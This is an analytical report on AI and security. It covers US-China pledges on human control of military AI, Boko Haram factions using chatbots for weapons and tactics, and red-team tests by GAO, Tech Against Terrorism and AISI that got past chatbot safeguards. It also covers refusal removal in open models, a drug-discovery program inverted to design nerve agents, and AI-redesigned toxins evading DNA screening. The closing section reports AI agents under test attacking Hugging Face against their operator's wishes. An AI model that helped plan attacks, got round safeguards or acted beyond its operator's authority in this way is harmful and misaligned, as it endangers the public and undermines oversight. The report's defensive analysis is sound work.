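When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the point. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser confirmed that the two countries had never made this statement before. The statement is short and not legally binding, but both governments put it in writing, and it is clear about which decision it covers.

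The statement of November 2026 is broader and much less certain. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. In its account, China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Udinmwen points out that neither side has explained how the agreement would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

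Bessent also gave two versions of the agreement in the same interview. In the first, people must be involved in "any" military decision, which goes beyond current US policy and could even rule out the automatic mode of the Phalanx gun. But he added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a human being involved. Under that version, a general could order an offensive and leave every later choice of target to drones. The public record does not show which version the two leaders accepted, if either.

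Neither promise would be easy to check. No instrument can measure how much a president relied on a computer's advice. Fujimoto and Benz explain that inspectors enforcing a Cold War missile treaty, by contrast, used neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical.

### Does a human decision solve the problem of speed?

A promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control addresses one real danger, that a machine's mistake could launch them directly. The two governments give up little by making this promise, since neither has said that it wants an automatic launch system. But Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which found that nuclear threats may be more believable when an automated system backs them, because the government then has less power to change its mind. A leader who wanted to frighten an enemy might therefore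 want to appear to have given up some control.

The promise does much less to address the speed of decisions. It does not specify how long the person must have, what information they must see or whether they need a second source. Both governments could keep the 2024 promise in Altmann and Sauer's scenario, where their conventional forces start fighting by accident. Each leader would still decide personally whether to use nuclear weapons, but in the middle of a war that neither had chosen. The broader promise of 2026 might prevent this if it covered every attack, but not if it covered only the start of a major operation.

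A more direct remedy, suggested by the trading halt in Chicago, is for governments to keep automated forces farther apart, or to program them to stop after one exchange of fire until a person allows them to continue. Each country could adopt such a rule alone, but it would worry that an enemy without the rule would keep shooting, so the rule is a good subject for negotiation. China and the United States have taken a small step in this direction. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that in September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The channel can help only if the forces leave enough time for a phone call, which takes minutes.

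The danger in all these scenarios is that a government could lose control of its forces, either because automated forces fought faster than leaders could act or because software had shaped a leader's options so heavily that little was left to decide. There is no public evidence that either has happened. The argument about speed is plausible but rests on reasoning and an imperfect comparison with a stock market. The simulations are good evidence that language models give inconsistent advice about nuclear threats, but they don't reliably indicate what any government's systems would do in a crisis.

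## Boko Haram's use of chatbots and the prospect of autonomous terrorist weapons

The United States and China can promise to keep people in charge of their own forces, but terrorist groups make no such promise, so states mostly try to limit the weapons and expertise these groups can obtain. Chatbots may now provide some of that expertise. The most detailed evidence comes from north-eastern Nigeria, where the Islamist group Boko Haram has fought the government since 2009 in a war that has killed tens of thousands of people. Boko Haram has two rival factions, the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's network, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS).

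### What former members described

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, asked former members of both factions how they had used AI. Her study draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* gives the study's publication date as 10 July 2026.

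The former members named six chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. "It is like a human robot! We used it a lot," one man said of AI, as quoted in ADF Magazine. Another, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), said, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." The former members said the factions used chatbots before an attack to identify captured military hardware, repair weapons and improve explosives. During an attack the factions asked for tactical advice, and afterwards they asked what had gone wrong. ASIS International also mentions ISWAP members who wanted to know how to jump defensive trenches.

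Both factions had set up specialist AI units behind the front line. Fighters passed questions to a commander or a member of the unit, who put them to a chatbot and sent back the answers. The units also managed accounts and paid subscriptions, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign operatives visited ISWAP's camps to train selected commanders, and some 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. JAS members said they had also received training, through different contacts. The chatbots sometimes refused to answer, but the former members described the refusals as manageable.

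Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) explains that leaders let only trusted, trained people use AI, not ordinary fighters, so that they could keep oversight of it. The factions apparently controlled access to the chatbots more successfully than the AI companies did. A faction that relies on a few operators, laptops and paid accounts could lose much of its access in one raid, but HSToday also notes that an organised unit lasts longer than the knowledge of any single member.

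Former members credited AI with more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks by smaller groups. One fighter said his side had once sent 200 men into battle and lost 60. He said AI helped them learn that sending only 20 sometimes made sense.

### What the interviews can establish

The study has 57 interviews but only 27 witnesses, who were recalling events from months or years earlier. A former fighter may exaggerate to interest a researcher, or play down his own part. He may also know only what his commander said the chatbot had advised. Still, the two factions are enemies and learned about AI from different people, so their members are unlikely to have agreed on a story. The interviews are good evidence that both factions took AI seriously and used it often.

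They are much weaker evidence that AI made the factions deadlier. The study does not measure how much AI improved the factions' abilities or claim that AI enabled attacks they could not otherwise have carried out. The story of the 200 fighters shows why the effect is hard to measure. Losing 30% of a force in one battle would make most commanders reconsider their tactics even without a chatbot.

The foreign trainers make it even harder to isolate AI's effect. Juelich thinks knowledge about AI spreads along the same routes as weapons skills, drone expertise and battlefield tactics. If a camp's attacks improved after a visit, either the chatbot or the visitor might have been the cause. The factions were also experimenting with drones, and Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* reports that fighters asked chatbots how to make drone-delivered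 explosives more effective.

Because the factions restricted access to AI, a better test would be to compare attacks by commanders who had access with attacks over the same months by commanders in the same faction who did not. The comparison would still be imperfect, because leaders presumably gave access to the commanders they rated most highly. Without a test of this kind, nobody can say how many deaths in Nigeria, if any, are due to chatbots. The AI companies may be able to check part of the account against their records, which could show what the units asked and what answers they received.

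### Why some analysts expect gradual change

In CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian expect AI to lower barriers for terrorists without transforming terrorism overnight. They argue that terrorist groups are usually cautious about technology because a failed experiment wastes money and can expose the whole network, while older methods work well enough. Guns and a few types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks over the past decade. AI can organise information and tailor it to the user, but it can't stop an untrained attacker from panicking or bungling the logistics. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore predict "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors".

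Juelich sounds much more alarmed than CSIS. She told AFP that terrorist groups had adopted AI "much faster, more extensive[ly]" and more systematically than researchers had thought, as reported in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. But her study mostly shows how widely the factions use AI, while CSIS estimates how much difference that use makes. CSIS also accepts that small improvements matter when a capable group already carries out many attacks, which fairly describes Boko Haram.

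An established insurgency may gain more from a chatbot than a lone attacker. Boko Haram already has fighters, weapons, money and places to hide, so technical advice could be the main thing it lacks. A lone attacker with the same advice would still have to find materials and carry out the attack. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) makes the general point that knowledge has rarely been the only barrier to catastrophic terrorism.

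It adds that a group which depends on local people for recruits and supplies has a reason to avoid indiscriminate slaughter. This applies unevenly in Nigeria, where ISWAP broke away in 2016 partly because it objected to the faction now called JAS killing Muslim civilians. Some of Juelich's interviewees were open to using mass-casualty weapons, such as chemical weapons, but both factions have so far used AI in conventional ways.

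A case in India shows how hard it is to tell whether AI made an attacker more capable. According to CSIS, Indian investigators allege that a man accused over a November 2025 bombing in Delhi had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make a rocket. ChatGPT added little if the videos alone would have taught him enough, but it may have added a lot if he needed answers to questions about them.

AI could also help a plotter avoid being caught, even if it doesn't improve his bomb. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, distinguishes this from an increase in his skill. If a plotter writes to an experienced bomb-maker for advice on explosives, that person may be an informant, or the police may be reading his messages. If he asks a chatbot instead, the police lose these chances to catch him.

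This second effect does not fit Boko Haram well, since AI brought its factions into contact with more outsiders. It is more worrying with lone attackers, though that depends on which chatbot they use. A company that runs a chatbot can notice suspicious questions and report them, as a person asked for help might, but nobody monitors a model that an attacker runs on his own laptop.

### What tests of chatbots have found

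In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four produced feasible attack plans, each within 12 hours. The plans covered bombings and attacks on the electrical grid. Every chatbot's safeguards reacted, for example by refusing to answer or suspending an account, but GAO's investigators got around them.

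GAO acknowledged that the information was not new, but concluded that the chatbots had assembled it into workable plans within hours, when this would otherwise take weeks or months. This claim about how much chatbots help attackers is important, but the published summary does not describe a second team that attempted the same task with a search engine. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and expert interviews, but did not try to carry them out. The test is therefore stronger evidence that determined users can get past safeguards than that they could complete an attack.

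The British nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism has tested many more models. For *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, published in July 2026, its researchers put almost 2,500 requests to 27 models. About a third of the responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what an easy web search would find. The researchers regard this result as a minimum because they asked each question once, with no follow-up.

In October the organisation released results for more than 130 models, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100, or if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. This standard is strict. A model with a 1-in-200 chance of giving such an answer to each request would have about a 63% chance of failing within 200 requests (1 − (199/200)^200). The standard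 makes sense because a terrorist group can keep asking, and one good answer may be enough. But most of the models that failed could still have refused nearly every request.

Some of the models that failed had also been deliberately altered. An open-weight model, or open model, is one whose developer publishes the underlying files, so anyone can download, run and modify it, including by removing its tendency to refuse requests. In the October test, for example, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B model scored 97 out of 100 before that change and about 3 afterwards, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi*.

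The score of 3 shows that the altered model almost never refuses, but it may still be a poor instructor. Small models make more mistakes than the best ones, and a mistake about explosives can kill the person who relies on it. That may be one reason Boko Haram's factions paid for subscriptions when free models were available. This disadvantage will shrink as open models improve, and CSIS judges that the newest open models are probably not far behind the large companies' models.

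### Drones in the hands of armed groups

AI can help armed groups by giving them advice. It could also replace the pilots of attack drones, which many groups already have. The Islamic State dropped grenades from shop-bought quadcopters during the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2016 and 2017. In October 2016, a bomb hidden in one of its drones killed two Kurdish fighters who had recovered the drone. CSIS reports that Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistan-based group, used a drone in 2023 to drop one of its members into Punjab.

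Acts Social's *Digital Shadows* describes an attempted attack by Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), a Boko Haram splinter group, on a military base in Borno, in north-eastern Nigeria. ISWAP used four drones carrying grenades. It was the first time the group had used drones for a direct attack rather than just surveillance.

None of these drones is known to have chosen its own target. A person can still choose the target when a drone flies without a pilot. In January 2018, 13 home-made drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia said that the drones had flown to preset coordinates and that its forces had stopped them all. The attackers had chosen the bases, so the drones were not autonomous weapons.

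No terrorist attack has been publicly confirmed to involve a drone or robot that selected its own victims. Fishman (2026), in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, expects terrorists and similar groups to carry out autonomous attacks "within the next few years", which implies that in March 2026 he did not think they had begun. Confirming such an attack might take time. Investigators in Ukraine needed readable computer code to show what one Russian drone had been looking for, and a bombed market in Borno might be examined much less thoroughly.

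However, under the ICRC's broad definition, which covers land mines, terrorists have used autonomous weapons for decades, in the form of hidden bombs that explode when someone drives over them. These bombs cannot seek out victims or tell them apart, but a drone with AI image recognition could search for people who match a description.

### Russell's argument and Scharre's reply

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the most important feature of autonomous weapons is their scalability. A thousand rifles need a thousand people to fire them, and those people must be recruited, fed and persuaded. Some may refuse to kill or may talk to the police. If a weapon needs no operator, a few people can launch as many as they can afford. Russell therefore considers cheap autonomous weapons potential weapons of mass destruction that would be easier to aim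 at one ethnic or political group than a nuclear bomb.

In November 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI weapons, released the fictional short film *Slaughterbots*. It shows palm-sized drones that recognise faces and kill people with a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers use them to murder politicians and then students. At the end of the film, Russell says that the drones' components already exist.

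Paul Scharre, who had also studied the Patriot shootdowns, published a reply the following month. He argued that the film depended on doubtful assumptions, namely that governments would mass-produce tiny killer drones, fail to develop defences against them and let terrorists obtain them in large numbers, and that the terrorists could organise a huge coordinated attack. Scharre took the threat of small drones seriously, but he thought that nets, jammers and other defences would develop alongside them.

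The war in Ukraine has since weakened his point about supply, because Ukraine now makes millions of attack drones a year. These drones are larger than those in the film, and people still pilot most of them, but adding terminal guidance costs little. The war supports Scharre's point about defences, since both armies now hang nets over important roads, but it also shows the limits of those defences, because drones still cause most of the casualties. A city could put nets around a parliament or a stadium entrance, but not around every bus stop. Jamming, the most common defence, disrupts a drone's radio link, so it doesn't stop drones that fly without one.

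Russell's argument is right about operators but leaves out most of the other work an attack requires. Suppose a group wants to launch 1,000 autonomous drones, each of which costs $500 and takes two hours to buy, assemble and test. The group needs no pilots, but it does need $500,000, 1,000 explosive charges, somewhere to store everything, and 2,000 hours of labour, which is ten weeks' work for five people. Five people can keep a secret better than 1,000 can, so autonomy does remove one of the main obstacles to an attack of this size. But the purchases and explosives still grow with the number of drones, and police can detect both. Preparations for a ten-drone attack would be much harder to notice, so small attacks are the more likely danger.

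### Why terrorists can use worse software

Brian Fishman, who once led Facebook's work against terrorist groups, also expects small attacks. He argues that three problems discourage armies from using autonomous weapons: poor accuracy, the cost when an expensive system fails, and the political damage from hitting the wrong target. All three matter less to terrorists, because their weapons are cheap and their targets are often unprotected civilians.

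Terrorists can use less precise targeting software than an army that wants to hit soldiers in a town and must tell them from shopkeepers. Software that can find a crowd is enough for a terrorist who wants to kill anyone in it, and even one looking for a particular kind of person may accept many mistakes. Fishman thinks that open image-recognition models could already sort vehicles by size, or people by clothing or skin colour, accurately enough for some groups. Such software is harder to use on the battlefield in Ukraine, where soldiers hide and use countermeasures, than on an ordinary street, where people do neither.

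Fishman recommends that AI companies do more to monitor misuse. He discloses that he has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of Cinder, which sells safety tools to AI developers. Readers can easily check his argument about accuracy without trusting him, but it is weaker as a prediction of what particular groups will do. A group like ISWAP wants support from the people it lives among, so it cannot be indifferent to whom it kills. The argument fits attackers with no such community much better, including the lone extremists who, CSIS warns, want mass casualties for their own sake.

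Meaningful human control would do little against this danger, because a terrorist who wants to kill civilians can be fully in control of each attack. The danger depends on whether he can get the weapon.

### What states and firms can still withhold

AI companies have the most control over models they run on their own computers. Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, points out that the developer of such a model can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it and for what. Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, which offers to help developers do this. All the chatbots that Boko Haram's former members named were available as online services. The factions relied on accounts and paid subscriptions that the companies could have closed, but the companies evidently did not use their control well enough.

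Better screening would have drawbacks. A company that blocks every question about weapons or chemicals will also turn away soldiers, students and farmers, and some of what the factions asked for was ordinary technical information. Looking for patterns across many accounts is more promising than judging each question alone, because an organised unit asks about captured hardware, explosives and tactics week after week, but it would require companies to examine more of their customers' conversations.

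Nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it. CSIS counted 368,944 text-generation models on the sharing site Hugging Face on one day in May 2026, and anyone could download them. If a site removes the versions that never refuse, newcomers will find them harder to get, but people who already have copies will keep them. Tech Against Terrorism proposes that governments and companies concentrate on testing models and on how altered versions circulate, rather than banning open models. Fishman wants Congress to make clear that deliberately adapting a model for a terrorist organisation counts as material support for terrorism. That would help prosecutors after an arrest and might deter someone in the United States, but it would do little to deter a commander in Borno.

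Commercial drones are almost as difficult to control as open models. Farmers, photographers and rescue teams use them, so a ban would harm many law-abiding people. The small computers that run image recognition are just as hard to withhold, as Russia's use of them shows. Explosives and detonators are easier to control because few people have a legitimate need for them, and governments have restricted them for generations. A group like Boko Haram can steal them or make its own, but they may be the hardest part for a lone attacker in a well-policed country to get.

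States can also protect their own arsenals better. Former members told Juelich that they had used AI to identify captured military equipment and fix weapons. A captured weapon used to be of limited value to a group without a manual or trained crew. If a chatbot can explain how the weapon works, armies have more reason to fit weapons with locks that still work after capture, like the PIN on some Ukrainian guidance systems.

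In Nigeria, control over access has weakened, mainly over access to expertise. Chatbots answer technical questions that once required an expert, and their safeguards do not reliably stop trained users. The interviews are good evidence of this, but they do not reliably show that more people died as a result. Control over access to drones has also weakened, mostly because of cheap consumer electronics, and AI contributed little. Terrorist weapons that select their own targets are still a forecast, though most of the parts are already on sale.

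## A drug-discovery program that designed nerve agents

Boko Haram's factions asked chatbots about existing weapons, such as conventional explosives. AI can also propose poisons that nobody has ever made. This poses a different problem for governments, which control chemical and biological weapons largely by listing dangerous substances. The best-known demonstration came from a small American drug-design company that had never considered that its software could be dangerous.

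### Reversing the score

A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to give a talk on how people might misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's team decided to try it, and Fabio Urbina and three co-authors published the result in 2022. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, by Ekins, one of the co-authors, reproduces the paper alongside slides on what happened next.

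The company's program uses a generator, trained on existing drug-like molecules, to propose new ones. Other models predict how strongly each new molecule would act on its target in the body and how poisonous it would be. The program combines these predictions into a score and steers the generator towards molecules like those that scored best.

Suppose one molecule scores 8 for its effect and 7 for toxicity, while another scores 6 and 1. A drug company subtracts toxicity, so the totals are 1 and 5, and the program ranks the safer molecule higher. If the company adds toxicity instead, the totals are 15 and 7, and the program ranks the more toxic one higher. Urbina's team made essentially this change, though the real scoring was more complicated.

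In under six hours the program produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included known nerve agents that had not been in the training data, and many new molecules predicted to be even more toxic. The job ran overnight on a 2015 Mac, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. "It wasn't any different from something we had done before," Urbina told the magazine.

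The authors withheld some details of their method, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more of them. Ekins later asked whether anyone should have done the work at all.

### What the result left open

WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* points out that the team never made any of the new molecules. Nobody therefore knows how many would be as toxic as predicted. The results included known nerve agents, which suggests that the program was searching in the right area. But a search for the highest predicted toxicity also collects molecules whose toxicity the model overestimates.

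As with the Patriot's false alarms, these mistakes could outnumber the real poisons even if the model is usually right, because very few molecules are that toxic. Whoever held the list would have to make and test the molecules to tell which were real poisons.

One sceptic of the experiment, von Csefalvay (2022), called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" in *A different shade of grey* and remarked that the world already had enough of them. He has a point about toxicity, since a few milligrams of an existing nerve agent can kill and a more toxic one would add little. But a new agent could still help an attacker because it would not be on any existing list of chemical weapons.

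### From a design to a weapon

The program produces only designs for molecules. Turning one into a weapon takes at least four more steps, and governments control some of those steps much more tightly than others.

| Step | What an attacker needs | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Ingredients and equipment | Export licences and checks by suppliers, mostly based on lists |
| Synthesis | The skill to make the substance and survive doing so | Scarce expertise, and inspections of declared chemical plants |
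| Stability | A product that lasts through storage and transport | Technical difficulty, with little legal control |
| Delivery | A way to reach the victims | Technical difficulty, police and intelligence work |

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, a purpose-built factory and plenty of money. When it released a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway in 1995, the agent was impure and the method of release was crude. The attack killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands, but it fell far short of what the cult wanted. Aum already had a design, since it used an agent that chemists had known for decades.

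A molecule generator does not help stabilize or deliver a nerve agent. It matters most for materials, where controls depend on knowing in advance what to look for.

### A ban on every poison, enforced with lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by their purpose. It covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use to poison people, so it already bans a new nerve agent made for that purpose, even if a computer proposed it.

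But inspectors and customs officers can't check what someone intends to do with a chemical, so they rely on lists. The Convention lists toxic chemicals and their ingredients, and member states must declare certain work with them and accept inspections. Export controls also use lists. A newly designed molecule won't be on any of these lists, and some of its ingredients may not be either.

In March 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned a former Russian spy with a nerve agent that was not on the Convention's lists. Chemists had known about its chemical family for decades, but member states did not agree to add the family until November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. If even 1% of Urbina's 40,000 candidates worked as predicted, one night of computing would have produced designs for 400 new agents. Listing whole families covers close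 variants but can miss a molecule with a new structure. Publishing a list of newly designed poisons would also give attackers ideas.

### AI-designed toxins and DNA orders

Biological controls have the same weakness, and researchers have tested it more thoroughly. Many natural toxins are proteins, which are chains of small units folded into a shape. That shape largely determines what a protein does, and different chains can fold into much the same shape. Scientists who want to make a protein often order the DNA that encodes it from a company, and many of these companies check orders against known dangerous sequences. AI tools can rewrite the chain while trying to preserve its shape, so these checks may miss the altered version.

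In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft tried this on one toxin with the biochemist David Baker. They sent the redesigned sequences to four DNA companies, and nearly all passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025). For a later, larger study in *Science*, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), researchers used openly available software to generate more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins, and thousands went undetected.

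The researchers then worked with the makers of the screening software to repair it, which greatly improved detection. An earlier version of the study, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues' *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, gives an average detection rate of 97% after the repair. This figure can't be compared directly with the near-zero detection in the first test, because that test covered a single toxin and the 97% applies only to variants that computer predictions rated as more likely to still work. Some screening tools had also performed better than others from the start.

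At that rate, three in every 100 of these variants would still pass. Someone who ordered 20 of them, hoping that one would get through, should expect about 19 alarms, each linked to a customer's name. This makes screening more useful than the detection rate alone suggests.

The researchers made none of the proteins, so no one knows how many would have been toxic. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told WBHM that laboratory tests would be an important check, but that treaties against biological weapons might prohibit such tests. He also asked which vulnerabilities nobody has found yet.

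James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA supplier, is more relaxed. His company has referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years, and he thinks the number of people really attempting misuse "may be very close to zero". This record is reassuring, although it can't include dangerous orders that the software missed.

Customers can also avoid these companies by buying a machine that makes DNA in their own laboratory. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) quotes Diggans on a 2023 US executive order that encouraged makers of such machines to screen their customers. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

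### Screening by function

Wittmann and colleagues call DNA synthesis a choke point because it is where a digital design becomes a physical object. A synthesis company could check what an ordered sequence would do, as well as whether it resembles a known threat. Software could predict the shape of the resulting protein, compare it with the shapes of known toxins and estimate whether it would act the same way. This could catch a redesigned toxin that nobody has listed, because it tests for the property that makes the toxin dangerous.

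A protein that causes harm in an entirely new way would be much harder to recognise. An expert comment published by the Science Media Centre calls predicting such proteins a significant future challenge.

False alarms would be a smaller problem for DNA companies than they were for Patriot crews. Suppose a company screens a million sequences a year and the software wrongly flags one in 1,000. If a biologist needs an hour to examine each of the 1,000 false alarms, examining them all would take one person about half a year. The company can also hold an order for days while someone calls the customer, whereas a Patriot crew had about a minute to judge an alarm.

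A good screening tool can also help an attacker, because the kind of toxicity model that could warn a supplier about a molecule also steered Urbina's generator towards poisons. Ekins and his colleagues have suggested offering such tools through a controlled online service, so that the owner can see how people use them. That would work for new models, but anyone can already download open-source software similar to the generator in the 2022 experiment.

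Chemistry would benefit less than biology from screening by function. A company that makes molecules to order could check the predicted toxicity of each one. But a supplier of ordinary ingredients sees only the ingredients, which may be harmless until someone combines them. Protection then depends more on how hard they are to combine.

### Can AI teach laboratory skills?

Researchers have tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, so far mostly in biology. In the largest trial, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants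 to use the internet and AI models from three leading companies, and 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and staff gave no technical instruction.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The trial therefore found no benefit from AI on its main measure, but nine successes are too few to rule one out. The result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had expected far more people to succeed, and with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

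The AI group did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Participants with AI also did better in a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, but the study was much smaller. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, random assignment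 would put at least three of them in the AI group 26% of the time. During preparations for the study, one version of ChatGPT often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one.

AI helps much more when the task is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as beginners with only the internet. The study had 57 participants, only some of whom were randomly assigned. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. This can sound like a larger effect than it is. If 20% of people succeeded without AI, 4.7 times the odds would mean that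 about 54% succeeded with it.

AI does not always improve attack plans, even on paper. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon (2026) recruited 527 non-experts to plan imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI. AI did not materially improve the chemical, biological or nuclear plans, but it did improve the radiological ones, and Amazon changed the model before release.

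The chemical result is the closest of these to the 2022 experiment. Experts judged 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans to contain expert-level instruction, yet the plans were technically no better overall than those written with a search engine. However, the study counted an improvement only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised one, so it could have missed a modest benefit. Nobody tried to carry out any of the plans.

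### Is skill still the barrier?

These results may mean that the need for practical skill still protects the public. AI helps people answer questions and write instructions, but in the laboratory they still contaminate samples, misread equipment and follow bad advice without noticing. This would explain why AI produced a fourfold gain in on-screen tasks but no clear gain in laboratory work.

The other reading is that the AI models of 2025 were not good enough. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined one task from the Cambridge trial, in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and join them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces. Only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that the rest had struggled with the hands-on work. But their notebooks showed that only 29 had used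 the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate among those 29 was 41%, compared with 21% for all 56, and many of the others had followed a plan that could not have worked.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of those 29 (41%) succeeded. If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan and the same share had succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the 29 may also have been more capable than the others. Practical skill clearly mattered too, because most of the 29 failed even with a workable plan.

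In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) think people overestimate how hard basic laboratory skills are to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. They accept that diagnosing failures no manual describes is a real obstacle, because it takes years of experience. AI may be eroding that obstacle too. AISI found that the best models outscored human experts by almost 90% on questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment. Answering a written question is easier than noticing the problem, but a beginner can now photograph a failed experiment and ask a model about it.

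On present evidence, lack of skill remains a substantial barrier for beginners, but the 2025 trials may not describe the models of late 2026. Repeating the Cambridge trial with current models would settle more than further argument could. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what such a repeat might mean. If it found that AI made beginners five times as successful, the forecasters would associate that with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The doubling is a judgment-based estimate, and a fivefold improvement is well above the range that the 2025 trial suggests.

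### Who gains from a new poison

All these studies recruited people without much expertise, who may have the least use for a newly designed nerve agent. Someone who can't make a known agent is unlikely to make an unknown one, for which no tested method exists. A government with trained chemists is better placed to do so, and could use an unlisted agent to hide a weapons programme from inspectors or make a poisoning harder to trace.

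*Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists had used Claude for risky biological research. Anthropic blocked the conversations, and Gounder stresses that no law required it to. Companies have also made such help harder to get. AISI's testers needed ten minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. They still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

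Control over access has weakened because AI can design dangerous substances faster than governments can list them. The evidence that AI can produce plausible designs is strong, and the DNA study showed that some of them could get past real screening software. There is much less evidence that anyone could turn an AI-designed molecule or protein into a weapon, and no public evidence that anyone has.

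## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to attack it. The models were running as AI agents, which means they used software tools to carry out long tasks. No armed force took part, but several want agents with similar skills. The attack is also the best-documented case of AI systems acting against their operator's wishes.

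### A test that many agents could not pass

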